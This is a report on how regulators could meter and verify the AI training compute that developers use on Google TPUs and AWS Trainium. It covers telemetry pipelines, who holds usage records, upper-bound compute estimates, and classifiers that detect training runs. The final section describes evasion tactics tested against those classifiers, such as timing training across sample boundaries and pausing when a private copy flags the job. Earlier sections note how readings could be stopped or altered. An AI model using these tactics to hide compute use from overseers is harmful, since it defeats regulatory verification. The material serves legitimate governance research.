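# Metering compute on Google TPUs and AWS Trainium when the chip's maker also runs the cloud

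## The chips, the firms and the question

Google and Amazon each design a chip for artificial intelligence (AI) and run a cloud business that rents out computers over the internet. Google's chip is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon's is Trainium, which customers rent through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google first designed TPUs more than a decade ago for its own needs, including voice recognition and translation, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). It opened them to outside cloud customers in 2018, according to the business news site Quartz. For years, outsiders could use either chip only by renting it in its designer's cloud, so the firm that designed a chip's usage counters also held the readings from them. This matters to governments because some of their AI rules depend on how much computing a developer has used.

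### What a chip can count

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. TPUs, Trainium chips and the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells are all accelerators. Developers use large fleets of them to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total in FLOP measures the amount of work done, much as kilowatt-hours measure the electricity used, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second.

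A hardware counter is a register on the chip that stores a running count of a certain event, such as an operation, a busy clock cycle or a transfer to or from memory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from the University of Chester, notes that Nvidia's H100 GPU already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. These counters are meant for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so they have little protection against tampering. Telemetry is the wider stream of readings that software automatically collects from chips and servers and stores. The allocation record is the operator's log of which chips it assigned to which customer and for how long.

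Someone who has no direct count of operations can still work out a total:

*operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that the work achieves. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second (a round number of the right order for a current accelerator). The run uses about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and about 9.1 × 10^24 at 35%, so those five percentage points determine whether it exceeds the 10^25 threshold in European law. An allocation record gives the number of chips and the time, and the chip's specification gives the peak rate, but utilisation has to come from counters or the developer's own logs.

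### Why governments want the figure

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, because capability is hard to define and harder to test in advance, while compute can be expressed as a number and tends to rise with capability. Ansari adds that others can detect training runs, which need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, and that states can restrict who gets the chips. Laws such as the EU AI Act therefore set compute thresholds. Under that Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP takes on extra duties.

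The proxy is rough because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A fixed threshold also ages quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Even a perfect total for a customer's account would not show how much computing went into any one model, because developers also run experiments and inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply and use of AI chips, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and half to inference. For 2024, it had estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs.

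Developers currently report their own compute figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on self-reported compute, and that none had set up an independent technical way to check whether a reported total was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

### Metering and verification

Metering means producing a figure for how much computing was used. Verification means giving someone who does not trust the party reporting that figure good grounds to accept or reject it.

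An electricity company often owns the meter and issues the bill. This works well for metering because the company knows its own meters, the readings go straight into its accounts, and nobody has to reconcile two firms' records. A customer who doubts the bill can read the dial herself, switch everything off and see whether it still turns, or ask an inspector to test the meter against one of known accuracy. Each of these checks relies on something outside the company's control. If the meter were in a locked room at the power station and only the company's staff could read it, the bill might be just as accurate, but the customer would lose most of these ways to check it.

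TPUs and Trainium chips in their makers' clouds resemble the meter in the locked room, with two differences. A developer that rents the chips can keep logs of its own jobs, so it is better placed than the customer in the story. But the party with doubts is usually a regulator, which is neither the buyer nor the seller. A customer and supplier have opposed interests over a bill, so an error in either's favour is likely to bring a complaint from the other. Their interests can coincide when the figure goes to a regulator, because a developer close to a threshold may prefer a low figure and a cloud company has little to gain from contradicting a large customer.

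It helps to distinguish four roles. The *maker* designs the accelerator, even if another company fabricates it. The *operator* runs the machines that contain it. The *developer* trains or serves a model on it, and the *outside checker* (a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body) must judge whether the reported figure is true. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains on Trainium in AWS, Amazon is the maker and operator and Anthropic is the developer. When Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trains the Gemini models on TPUs, Google is the maker, operator and developer. Amazon also develops models. In December 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) described Amazon's release of Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model with openly published weights.

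### How Nvidia differs

Nvidia mostly sells its accelerators to firms that operate them. Its largest buyers are the "hyperscalers", the few companies with the biggest data centres, and four or five customers have accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Amazon is one of these buyers. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in December 2026 that the company had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more over two years (Haranas 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

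An AWS customer can rent an Nvidia GPU or a Trainium chip, perhaps in the same region, but the firms' roles differ between the two. Nvidia designed the GPU's counters and has a record of the sale, while Amazon has the GPU and the log of who used it. With Trainium, Amazon designed the counters and holds the chip and all the records. A sale between two firms also appears in both firms' accounts, but there is no sale when Google installs a TPU in its own data centre. This leaves outsiders with less evidence of how many chips exist. Epoch AI, which estimates how many accelerators each maker has shipped, finds that exact numbers are mostly undisclosed for all of them, and that Nvidia has released the most informative totals.

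An operator's usage log can still be false when another company made the chip. Nvidia's sales records show where a GPU went, but not what anyone computed on it.

### How much computing runs on TPUs and Trainium

Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit measures what a fleet could do at full speed, not how much of that capacity was used. It also ignores differences in memory and software, which Epoch AI acknowledges can make an H100-equivalent of one chip more useful than that of another for a given job.

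Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Google is the largest holder. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. About three quarters of that share is TPUs, so Google's own TPUs make up nearly a fifth of the total. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

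The public figures for Trainium are less complete and come from Amazon. Garman said in December 2025 that AWS had deployed more than a million of the chips, according to TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*. A few months later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers had committed to spend over $225 billion on Trainium, according to earnings call remarks published by Amazon. By then Trainium2 had largely sold out, and customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from broad availability. In October 2026 Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That would be about 2.25 million a year, but Jassy did not separate Trainium from the Nvidia GPUs that Amazon also installs.

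Some customers use Trainium without knowing it. Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses send requests to AI models without renting any particular chip, runs most of its inference on Trainium. When customers asked Garman how to benefit from the chip, he told them they were probably already using it.

Many leading developers rely on TPUs or Trainium. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's total computing, on chips of every kind, and the developer's known or reported ties to the two chips. The information on ties comes from Vahdat, Amazon, TechTarget and Quartz.

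| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Ties to TPUs and Trainium |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Multi-gigawatt commitment to Trainium; reported talks with Google over TPUs |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini models trained and served on TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Multi-gigawatt commitments to both chips; Project Rainier, a Trainium cluster for training Claude |
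| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Reported multibillion-dollar deal for access to TPUs |

SpaceXAI, the fifth developer in the estimates, had about 0.6 million. Anthropic is the clearest case of an independent developer that depends on both makers, since it owns very little of the hardware it uses. OpenAI also owns little, but it rents from more clouds and committed to Trainium only recently.

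The top of the range for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom, while for OpenAI it is less than twice the bottom. Epoch AI attributes the wide range for DeepMind to Google not having said how it divides its fleet between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. OpenAI has published yearly figures for its capacity, measured in electrical power.

### The question

As of December 2026, Trainium is still cloud-only, though Amazon intends to offer it outside AWS at the end of 2027. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Google now also supplies TPU systems to customers' own data centres and to other providers such as Oracle, so TPUs are no longer cloud-only.

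Where Google or Amazon still runs the chips it designed, the question is whether this makes a developer's compute use easier to measure or makes the measurement harder for anyone outside the firm to verify.

Metering could be easier when the chip's maker also runs the cloud, because one company has everything needed to calculate total compute. Google knows what its chips' counters measure, decides which chips a customer gets, and bills for them, so it can calculate the total without asking another company for data. Cloud providers already keep many of the necessary records for commercial reasons. Ansari rates their billing records and related data as usable for oversight today, while tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs years of research and development.

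Metering may be harder for an outside checker when one company makes the chips and runs the cloud, because the maker's counters, the operator's logs and the invoices then all come from that company. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, since a company that wanted to misreport could make them agree. When the developer is Google DeepMind, Google also holds the records used to check its own compliance.

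Both can be true, because the first is about metering and the second is about verification. How much the second should worry a regulator depends on what the regulator can learn about a developer's computing without relying on what Google or Amazon reports.

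## What Google and Amazon record, and who can read it

Google and Amazon both know which chips a customer rented and for how long. But the documented readings of how hard those chips worked come from software inside the customer's rented machine. On a TPU machine with Google's standard software, Google receives a copy of these readings by default. On a Trainium machine, the customer decides whether to send AWS a copy, and AWS says it has built its servers so that its own staff cannot look inside the machine.

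### Three streams of records

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, which AWS calls an instance. It is a computer defined in software that runs on a physical server. The customer controls the virtual machine's operating system and can install, change or remove programs there. The cloud operator controls the physical server, called the host, along with the network and the building.

The operator's systems create the allocation records. A customer cannot add or return a chip without going through those systems, so it can change the records only by changing what it rents. It can also keep its own copy of what it ordered.

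The operator also collects host and facility telemetry, which covers the servers' condition, the traffic between them, and their power and cooling. These readings can show that a machine was busy, but they don't count arithmetic operations.

The remaining stream consists of counters that software reads inside the customer's machine. The maker writes this software, but the customer has administrator rights on the machine and so decides whether the software runs and with what settings. This stream is the most useful for working out utilisation, but the operator has the least control over it.

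### From a TPU to Google's database

A TPU reading starts in the chip's registers. *Monitor TPUs*, Google Cloud's guide for customers, describes finished metrics but not these registers or the firmware that manages them. The most relevant metric is TensorCore utilisation. The TensorCore is the part of the chip that does the matrix arithmetic, and Google divides the number of operations it performed in a sampling period by the number it could have performed. The result is close to the utilisation term in the formula for total compute. Another metric, duty cycle, measures only the share of time in which the chip was processing something.

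A machine-learning program uses a TPU through a library called libtpu. The library includes the drivers, the compiler and the runtime, according to an unofficial copy of Google's *TPU Monitoring Library* page. A customer's program can read live metrics from the library, but the customer relies on Google's code to interpret what the chip is doing.

Google also wrote the AI Telemetry Collector, which gathers metrics inside the virtual machine. It gets duty cycle and memory use from the runtime while a job is active. It reads TensorCore utilisation and memory-bandwidth use directly from the device, whether or not a job is running. Chatterjee and Nasiri explain in *Stop Training Blind*, a post on Google's developer forum, that these direct readings travel over the PCIe bus, which connects the chip to the rest of the server. A job that avoided Google's runtime should therefore still show up as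 TensorCore activity.

Google pre-installs the collector in its TPU version of Ubuntu Linux, and the collector starts when the machine boots. It labels each reading with the customer's project, the machine and the zone, then sends it to Cloud Monitoring, Google's service for storing and charting such data. The readings go into Monarch, Google's global monitoring database, according to Chatterjee and Nasiri.

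By default, Google receives metrics on how busy each chip was, how much memory the job used and how long certain transfers took. One metric also includes the name and version of the customer's machine-learning framework. The metrics in Google's guide do not include the customer's code, training data or model.

The customer can stop this flow at several points:

- It can stop the collector with a single command, which Chatterjee and Nasiri give in their post.
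- It can lengthen the interval between readings or replace the whole configuration file.
- It can send the readings only to its own monitoring system. In the sample configuration, Google Cloud warns that leaving out its own entry cuts off Cloud Monitoring.
- It can build a custom operating system image, which has no collector unless the customer installs one.

Most customers have little reason to do any of this, since the standard metrics are free and help them find faults, but a developer that wanted to hide its utilisation would. Google could notice, because it would receive no utilisation readings from thousands of chips that its allocation records listed as in use. It could not work out the missing readings from those records.

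False readings would be harder to notice than missing ones. Someone with administrator rights in the virtual machine controls the collector's settings and could try to send altered values. Google's guide does not describe a signature or other check that would reveal this. Google could also change how libtpu or the collector calculates a metric, or change a value after it reaches the database. A customer that kept its own copy of the readings could detect a change in the database, but would have more trouble detecting a change to libtpu, because both copies would contain the same error.

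Google may also be able to read a TPU from outside the virtual machine, as it does with GPUs. Google Cloud's *GCE GPU monitoring guide* describes "out-of-band" telemetry, which Google collects from the infrastructure itself. Its TPU guide contains no equivalent statement about utilisation. Some TPU metrics do include operator-side details. For example, the health status of a TPU machine comes with the identity of the physical server and the cluster that contains it. Google therefore has some information about the hardware from outside the customer's machine, but whether it can read TensorCore utilisation that way is undocumented.

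Developers use XProf, Google's profiler, to trace in more detail how a job spends its time on the chip. Google does not mention XProf in the monitoring guide, so it is unclear from the guide whether any part of a trace reaches Google. Google says that it samples a machine's health every 60 seconds and that a reading can take up to seven minutes to appear, but the guide gives no retention period for these readings or any other data.

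### From a Trainium chip to the customer's terminal

AWS's software for Trainium, called Neuron, includes a driver, the part of the operating system that communicates with the chip. The driver runs in the customer's instance and makes some of its readings available through sysfs, a set of files that Linux uses to expose hardware information. AWS has added to these readings over time. In November 2024, AWS fixed a flaw in the driver that might have let a program gain higher privileges. A customer would not need such a flaw to interfere with the readings, because it already has administrator rights in its own instance.

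Other companies' tools can collect Trainium readings too. The collector described in *AWS Neuron*, documentation from the monitoring vendor Bindplane, gathers utilisation, operation rates and memory errors, and can also gather the chip's power draw.

AWS's tool, neuron-monitor, also runs inside the instance. It collects every group of metrics every five seconds unless the customer changes the settings, according to AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide*. For each active NeuronCore, the processing unit of a Trainium chip, it reports utilisation and floating-point operations per second. Adding up those rates over time would give a total in FLOP, so in principle Trainium's metrics give a more direct figure than the TPU metrics.

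That figure may not be a hardware count, however. AWS lists it among the metrics for each application, and the separate group labeled as hardware counters contains only memory errors. AWS added the figure to its tools in February 2023 and called it "model FLOPS" in the release notes, *Neuron System Tools*. AWS does not explain the method in the guide, but the name suggests that the software may calculate the figure from the customer's compiled model instead of counting operations on the chip. If so, someone could falsify it by altering only the software.

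The larger difference from Google's arrangement is that the customer controls where the readings go. The neuron-monitor tool writes them as text to standard output, which is the customer's terminal or another program the customer connects. AWS supplies a script that sends them to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, but the customer has to run it. The customer can instead send them to Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, or discard them. The customer decides how long to keep readings outside CloudWatch, and the guide gives no retention period for readings sent to CloudWatch.

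The customer also starts any detailed profile, either from its own code or by changing a setting before the job runs, according to AWS's *Neuron Profiler 2.0 (Beta) User Guide*. The older tool, described in AWS's *Neuron Profiler User Guide*, reports the instructions that each part of the chip executed and the data it moved. Such a profile shows much more about what a job did than a utilisation percentage does, but it exists only if the customer chose to create it.

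If a customer never connects neuron-monitor to CloudWatch, AWS needs another source of data on the chips' utilisation. AWS does not say in its Neuron guides whether the driver or the runtime reports anything to it automatically.

### What AWS can see from outside the instance

AWS says there is no way for any person or system to log in to the servers that run its modern instances, or to read an instance's memory. These servers use the Nitro System, AWS hardware and software launched in 2017 that separates the customer's workload from the equipment that manages the server. Nitro's hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, has no remote login. Staff who maintain a server have to use a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits. AWS says none of these commands gives access to customer data on the server.

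AWS explicitly extends its promise of confidentiality to Trainium. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that no Amazon employee can access an instance on Nitro or the data that customers send to an accelerator. In a presentation, AWS (2026) repeated this promise for AI accelerators and said that it had written the restrictions on operator access into its service terms.

If these claims are accurate, AWS cannot get neuron-monitor's output by reading the instance's memory, and the figures stay with the customer until the customer sends them out. The design that AWS sells as protection for customers' data therefore also limits the usage records AWS can keep.

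It is less clear whether AWS could read the chip's counters by another route. Its Nitro documentation covers customer data and does not mention accelerator counters. A utilisation percentage reveals something about a customer's work, but AWS does not say whether it counts as customer data. The documentation also does not list what AWS's maintenance commands can return. A command that reported how busy a chip was, without exposing any memory, might be compatible with all of AWS's promises.

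AWS says in its *Passive communications design* that Nitro components never start outbound communication while in production. They wait for commands, act on them and return results. They would therefore not stream counter readings to AWS unprompted, but AWS's systems could still request any reading that the commands allow.

There is some evidence that AWS engineers really cannot log in to the servers. AWS admits that in rare cases they cannot diagnose a subtle fault on a live server and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware. The company would have little reason to accept that inconvenience if its engineers could log in. In late 2022, AWS also hired the security firm NCC Group to check its claims. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review focused on AWS's claims about the security of Nitro's commands. A design review does not establish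 what every Nitro server runs today, and AWS could change the system because it builds it.

Nitro protects a customer from AWS, so it does little to limit what Amazon can learn when Amazon is the customer. Amazon can run neuron-monitor on the instances it uses to train its own models, as any developer can. Nitro's protection matters for companies such as Anthropic, which rent Trainium and have reasons to keep the details of their work private.

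AWS has documented what its staff cannot reach. Google makes no comparable claim in its TPU monitoring guide, though it has documented what its software sends. The guide does not cover Google's internal access rules, so the omission does not show that Google's staff can freely inspect customers' machines.

### How Google measures its own fleet

Google knows more about its own teams' computing. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company measures its whole TPU fleet for internal work, whereas earlier Google papers on TPUs mostly covered the design and speed of individual chips. The paper does not cover cloud customers or identify the internal teams, though Google DeepMind's jobs are presumably included.

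Their measure is called ML Productivity Goodput, where "goodput" means useful output as opposed to mere activity. It multiplies three fractions:

*ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput*

Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's total chip-time during which jobs have all the chips they need. A large training job makes no progress if one of its chips is missing, so time when only some are ready does not count. Runtime goodput is the share of that allocated time in which a job makes progress and saves it in a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model's state from which training can resume. Program goodput compares the program's ideal running time with its actual running time.

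Google estimates the ideal time from the program's graph, a map of the mathematical operations the program requires. It estimates the number of floating-point operations from the graph before the compiler optimises it, then calculates how long the chips would take at their peak rate. This part of the method needs the program, the chip's specifications and a clock, but not a hardware counter for operations.

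Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chip-hours of capacity. Jobs have all their chips for 95,000 of those hours and make progress that is saved during 76,000, running at half of the ideal speed. The three fractions are 95%, 80% and 50%, and the overall score is their product, 38%. The useful work equals 38,000 chip-hours at peak speed. For chips that can perform 10^15 operations per second, that is about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

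The chips would probably not have performed exactly that number of operations. If a job fails, the measure leaves out the work the chips did after the last checkpoint. The compiler can also add operations, such as recalculating a result to save memory, or remove unnecessary ones. Google designed the measure to find waste, so a regulator that wanted to count every operation in a training run would need a different total from the same records.

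Google can also break its results down in ways a customer's allocation record does not allow. It separates training, real-time serving and bulk inference, and it can sort jobs by model architecture, product area or type of chip. It has tracked how one change to its compiler affected the 150 most costly workloads.

The paper also explains why simpler measures are not enough. Occupancy, the share of accelerators that the scheduler has allocated to jobs, counts a chip as busy even if it is waiting for data. Duty cycle shows that a chip is in use but not how much of its arithmetic capacity the job uses. Both are easy for an operator to collect but can stay high while a job does little useful work. Google receives duty cycle and TensorCore utilisation from its customers' TPUs by default, but its guide lists no metric that contains the program's graph, which Google would need to calculate program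 goodput for customers in the same way.

Wongpanich and colleagues describe their method in this paper but publish few of their measurements. They report that scheduling goodput exceeded 95% for jobs of every size, and that one technique helped a language model with 500 billion parameters reach 72% of peak arithmetic speed on 1,024 chips. They withhold specific measurements of capacity, occupancy and duty cycle for proprietary reasons, and some of their charts show illustrative data or unnamed groups of jobs. The paper is good evidence that Google can measure its internal computing in detail, but no one could use it to check a figure for a particular Gemini model.

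AWS does not describe a comparable measure for its Trainium fleet in its Neuron or Nitro documentation. It may well have one for its own jobs, since any operator of a fleet that size would want to know how well it uses the chips.

### Who holds each stream

The billing system, at the end of the path, depends more on allocation than on utilisation. A customer who stops Google's collector or ignores neuron-monitor still occupies the chips, and the operator's record of that does not change. Google also keeps audit logs of administrative actions, such as those a customer takes to manage its machines, and shows customers their daily TPU usage in a tool called Capacity Planner. Neither firm's monitoring guide explains how utilisation readings relate to the bill, or how long it keeps billing records.

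The claim that the maker "holds all the readings" is therefore accurate for allocation and for Google's internal jobs. Google holds cloud customers' TPU utilisation readings only while the collector runs and exports to Google. AWS does not hold customers' Trainium utilisation readings unless the customer sends them or AWS has a route that it has not documented. Makers still influence readings they do not hold, because they write the software that produces them.

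In the table, "customer" means a separate company that rents the chips. When Google or Amazon trains its own models, it also fills the customer's role.

| Firm and stream | Who holds the records | Who can read them | Who could alter or stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: allocation records | Google; the customer may keep copies | Google; the customer, for its own chips | Google |
| Google: host and facility telemetry | Google | Google; the customer sees some machine-health readings | Google |
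| Google: counters read in the customer's machine | The customer, and Google while the collector exports to it | The customer, and Google's monitoring service for what it receives | The customer, through the collector's settings; Google, through its software and database |
| Google: measurements of its internal jobs | Google | Google; outsiders see selected results | Google |
| Amazon: allocation records | Amazon; the customer may keep copies | Amazon; the customer, for its own instances | Amazon |
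| Amazon: host and facility telemetry | Amazon, though it does not document the contents | Amazon | Amazon |
| Amazon: counters read in the customer's machine | The customer, and Amazon if the customer uses CloudWatch | The customer, and CloudWatch for what it receives; any other access by Amazon is undocumented | The customer, through its control of the instance; Amazon, through the Neuron software and CloudWatch |

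## The case that one record-keeper makes metering easier

Google and Amazon already keep most of the records a regulator would need to estimate a cloud customer's computing, because they use them to bill customers and maintain their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud operators as intermediaries, much as they use banks to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Developers would still report their own figures, but the regulator could compare them with records the developers do not control.

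The proposal covers every large cloud operator, including those that buy their chips from Nvidia. It is easier to carry out when only one firm operates a given chip, as is still the case with Amazon's Trainium.

### The records that operators already keep

Heim and colleagues drew on operators' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial operators in late 2023 and early 2024. They judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter their billing records.

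A customer could change the operator's power and network readings by running its job differently, but that would probably make the job less efficient. The same applies to readings from inside a server, which only some operators collect.

The operator built the network, so it also knows which of a customer's chips could have worked together. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange data constantly, so chips with no fast connection between them are unlikely to have worked on the same job.

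Heim and colleagues conclude that an operator can use such records to estimate how much computing a customer used, which they call compute accounting. They conclude that the operator can also judge whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, which they call workload classification. Neither requires the operator to read the customer's code.

### Why it helps to have one operator per chip

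A regulator that collects figures from many operators has to make sure they all measure the same thing. Suppose two operators each report that a customer's chips ran at 40% utilisation. One averages over all the hours the customer had the chips, and the other counts only the hours when a job was running. If the second customer's jobs ran for 80% of the time, its chips did a fifth less work than the first's. When a single firm designs the chip, writes the monitoring software and runs the data centres, it can apply one definition to the whole fleet, and the regulator has to learn that definition only once.

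Chips are also easier to count when their maker runs the cloud. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report that some buyers of Nvidia's chips deal with Nvidia directly, while others go through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. They consider it infeasible to follow every chip through the paperwork.

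Visits to data centres can also fail to detect that equipment is gone. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already left.

Amazon installs Trainium chips in its own data centres, with no resellers involved, so its inventory should list every one in service. The same was true of Google's TPUs until Google began delivering them to customers' buildings in 2026. A regulator can ask Amazon alone how many Trainium chips a developer used. For Nvidia GPUs, it would first have to find out which clouds the developer rented from and whether the developer also owned any.

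### From chip-hours to FLOP

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing what clouds provide to their customers. Each operator would calculate a customer's total compute from the number of chips, their peak rate, their utilisation and the time they spent on the customer's jobs. An operator that cannot measure utilisation could assume a default value or estimate the total from power consumption. Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in proportion to performance, so an operator would need to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip. Google and Amazon are well placed to do this because they can run jobs of known size on their own chips and record how much power the chips draw.

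Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, shows what the calculation gives for a large customer. A full pod, the largest group of Ironwood chips that Google connects with its dedicated chip-to-chip network, has 9,216 chips. Each has a peak rate of 4,614 teraFLOPS, or 4.614 × 10^15 operations per second, in the 8-bit number format called FP8. If a customer rents a pod for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds, the most it can perform is:

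*4.614 × 10^15 × 9,216 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP*

At 40% utilisation, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the customer passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 6.8 days.

The peak rate depends on the number format. A format with fewer bits stores each number less precisely but lets the chip work faster. Ironwood's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic is half its 8-bit rate, so with the 16-bit format every total halves and the customer takes twice as long to reach the threshold.

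| Average utilisation | 8-bit: FLOP in 30 days | 8-bit: days to reach 10^25 | 16-bit: FLOP in 30 days | 16-bit: days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (upper bound) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.7 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.4 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 10.9 |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 | 6.8 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 13.6 |
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9.1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 18.1 |

A customer's allocation record does not include the number format, and a developer can use more than one format in the same job. Someone who knows only that the customer had a pod for 30 days, and assumes utilisation between 30% and 50%, would estimate between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU threshold of 10^25, so the uncertainty would not change whether the customer is over it. If the customer had the pod for only a week, the range would fall on both sides of the threshold.

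An example from Heim and colleagues has a similar problem. They estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order revoked in January 2025. Their numbers imply a peak rate of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. Epoch AI's estimate that an Ironwood chip equals about 2.3 H100s implies an 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 for the H100. At that rate, about 19,000 chips would be enough, so an operator that waited for an order of 60,000 would miss the customer.

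### What an upper bound can settle

Allocation records alone let an operator calculate the most computing a customer could have done. The operator multiplies the number of chips by the time and by the peak rate in the fastest number format, assuming the chips were never idle. Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical compute budget. The calculation needs no readings from inside the customer's machine, so it still works if the customer has switched off Google's collector or never sent its Trainium readings to AWS.

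The upper bound is most useful for ruling customers out. A customer would need at least 600,000 chip-hours on Ironwood, or about 69 chips running for a year, to perform 10^25 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. A regulator could disregard any customer who used less, provided they had no chips elsewhere. Heim and colleagues expect that few customers of any cloud will have access to enough computing power to train a frontier model, so the regulator could concentrate on those few.

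For a customer above the threshold, the bound shows only that a large training run was possible. The customer with the Ironwood pod could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations but might have spent the month on small experiments. If counters show that the chips ran at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the most that could have gone into one model falls to 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

That lower figure is still an upper bound for any one model, as Heim and colleagues point out. The customer could have used nearly all of that compute to train one model well over the EU threshold, or to train five models with 8.8 × 10^24 operations each, all under it. The account would show the same total in both cases.

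Heim and colleagues suggest asking the developer to close this gap by declaring what it used the chips for, such as several small models. The operator would check whether its records were consistent with the declaration and, if they were not, could ask for an explanation or refer the case to the regulator. The more an operator can tell about the kind of work a customer did, the better it can check such a declaration.

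### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between the chips and little traffic to the internet. An operator could look for this pattern with simple rules, or train a machine-learning classifier on examples of known jobs.

For such classifiers, policy papers most often cite an accuracy of 95% on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data. The team ran 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 GPUs and labelled each one with the neural network it was training. The networks were 26 versions of ten main designs, including image-recognition and language models. A classifier received about a minute of readings from a GPU, such as its utilisation,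 memory use, temperature and power draw, and had to identify the version.

Their best initial classifier was right 93% of the time when the readings came from the middle of a job. For readings from the first minute, accuracy was 83% or less. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because all jobs begin by loading and preparing data, whatever the model. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) later reported accuracy above 95%, using better ways to handle recordings of different lengths.

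Every labelled job in the data was AI training, so the classifiers never had to distinguish training from inference or scientific computing. The results are often overstated, as when Ansari describes the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training. They do show that ordinary readings contain enough information to tell one kind of model from another, which suggests that the coarser distinction between training and other work is possible too.

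Heim and colleagues also caution that in most of these studies, researchers ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than a commercial cloud would see, and on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate, they add, could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Nobody in the MIT work was trying to hide anything, and in April 2026 Ansari wrote that there had still been no systematic tests against deliberate evasion.

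Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such tests in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine basic readings that Nvidia's management software provides without slowing the job. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training samples.

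They then ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and retrained the classifier on the results. Some disguises mixed small amounts of training into a stream of inference, while others imitated mining. To see how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on all but one kind and tested it on the one left out. The average accuracy was 92%.

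Evasion was hardest to detect when the evader knew how the classifier worked. In one case, the job trained for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second samples, so other work took up most of each sample. In another, the evader ran its own copy of the classifier and stopped training whenever the copy began to flag the job. The retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of such attempts when it had not been trained on that kind. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised jobs that ran on several GPUs together, but the largest of these used only eight GPUs, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

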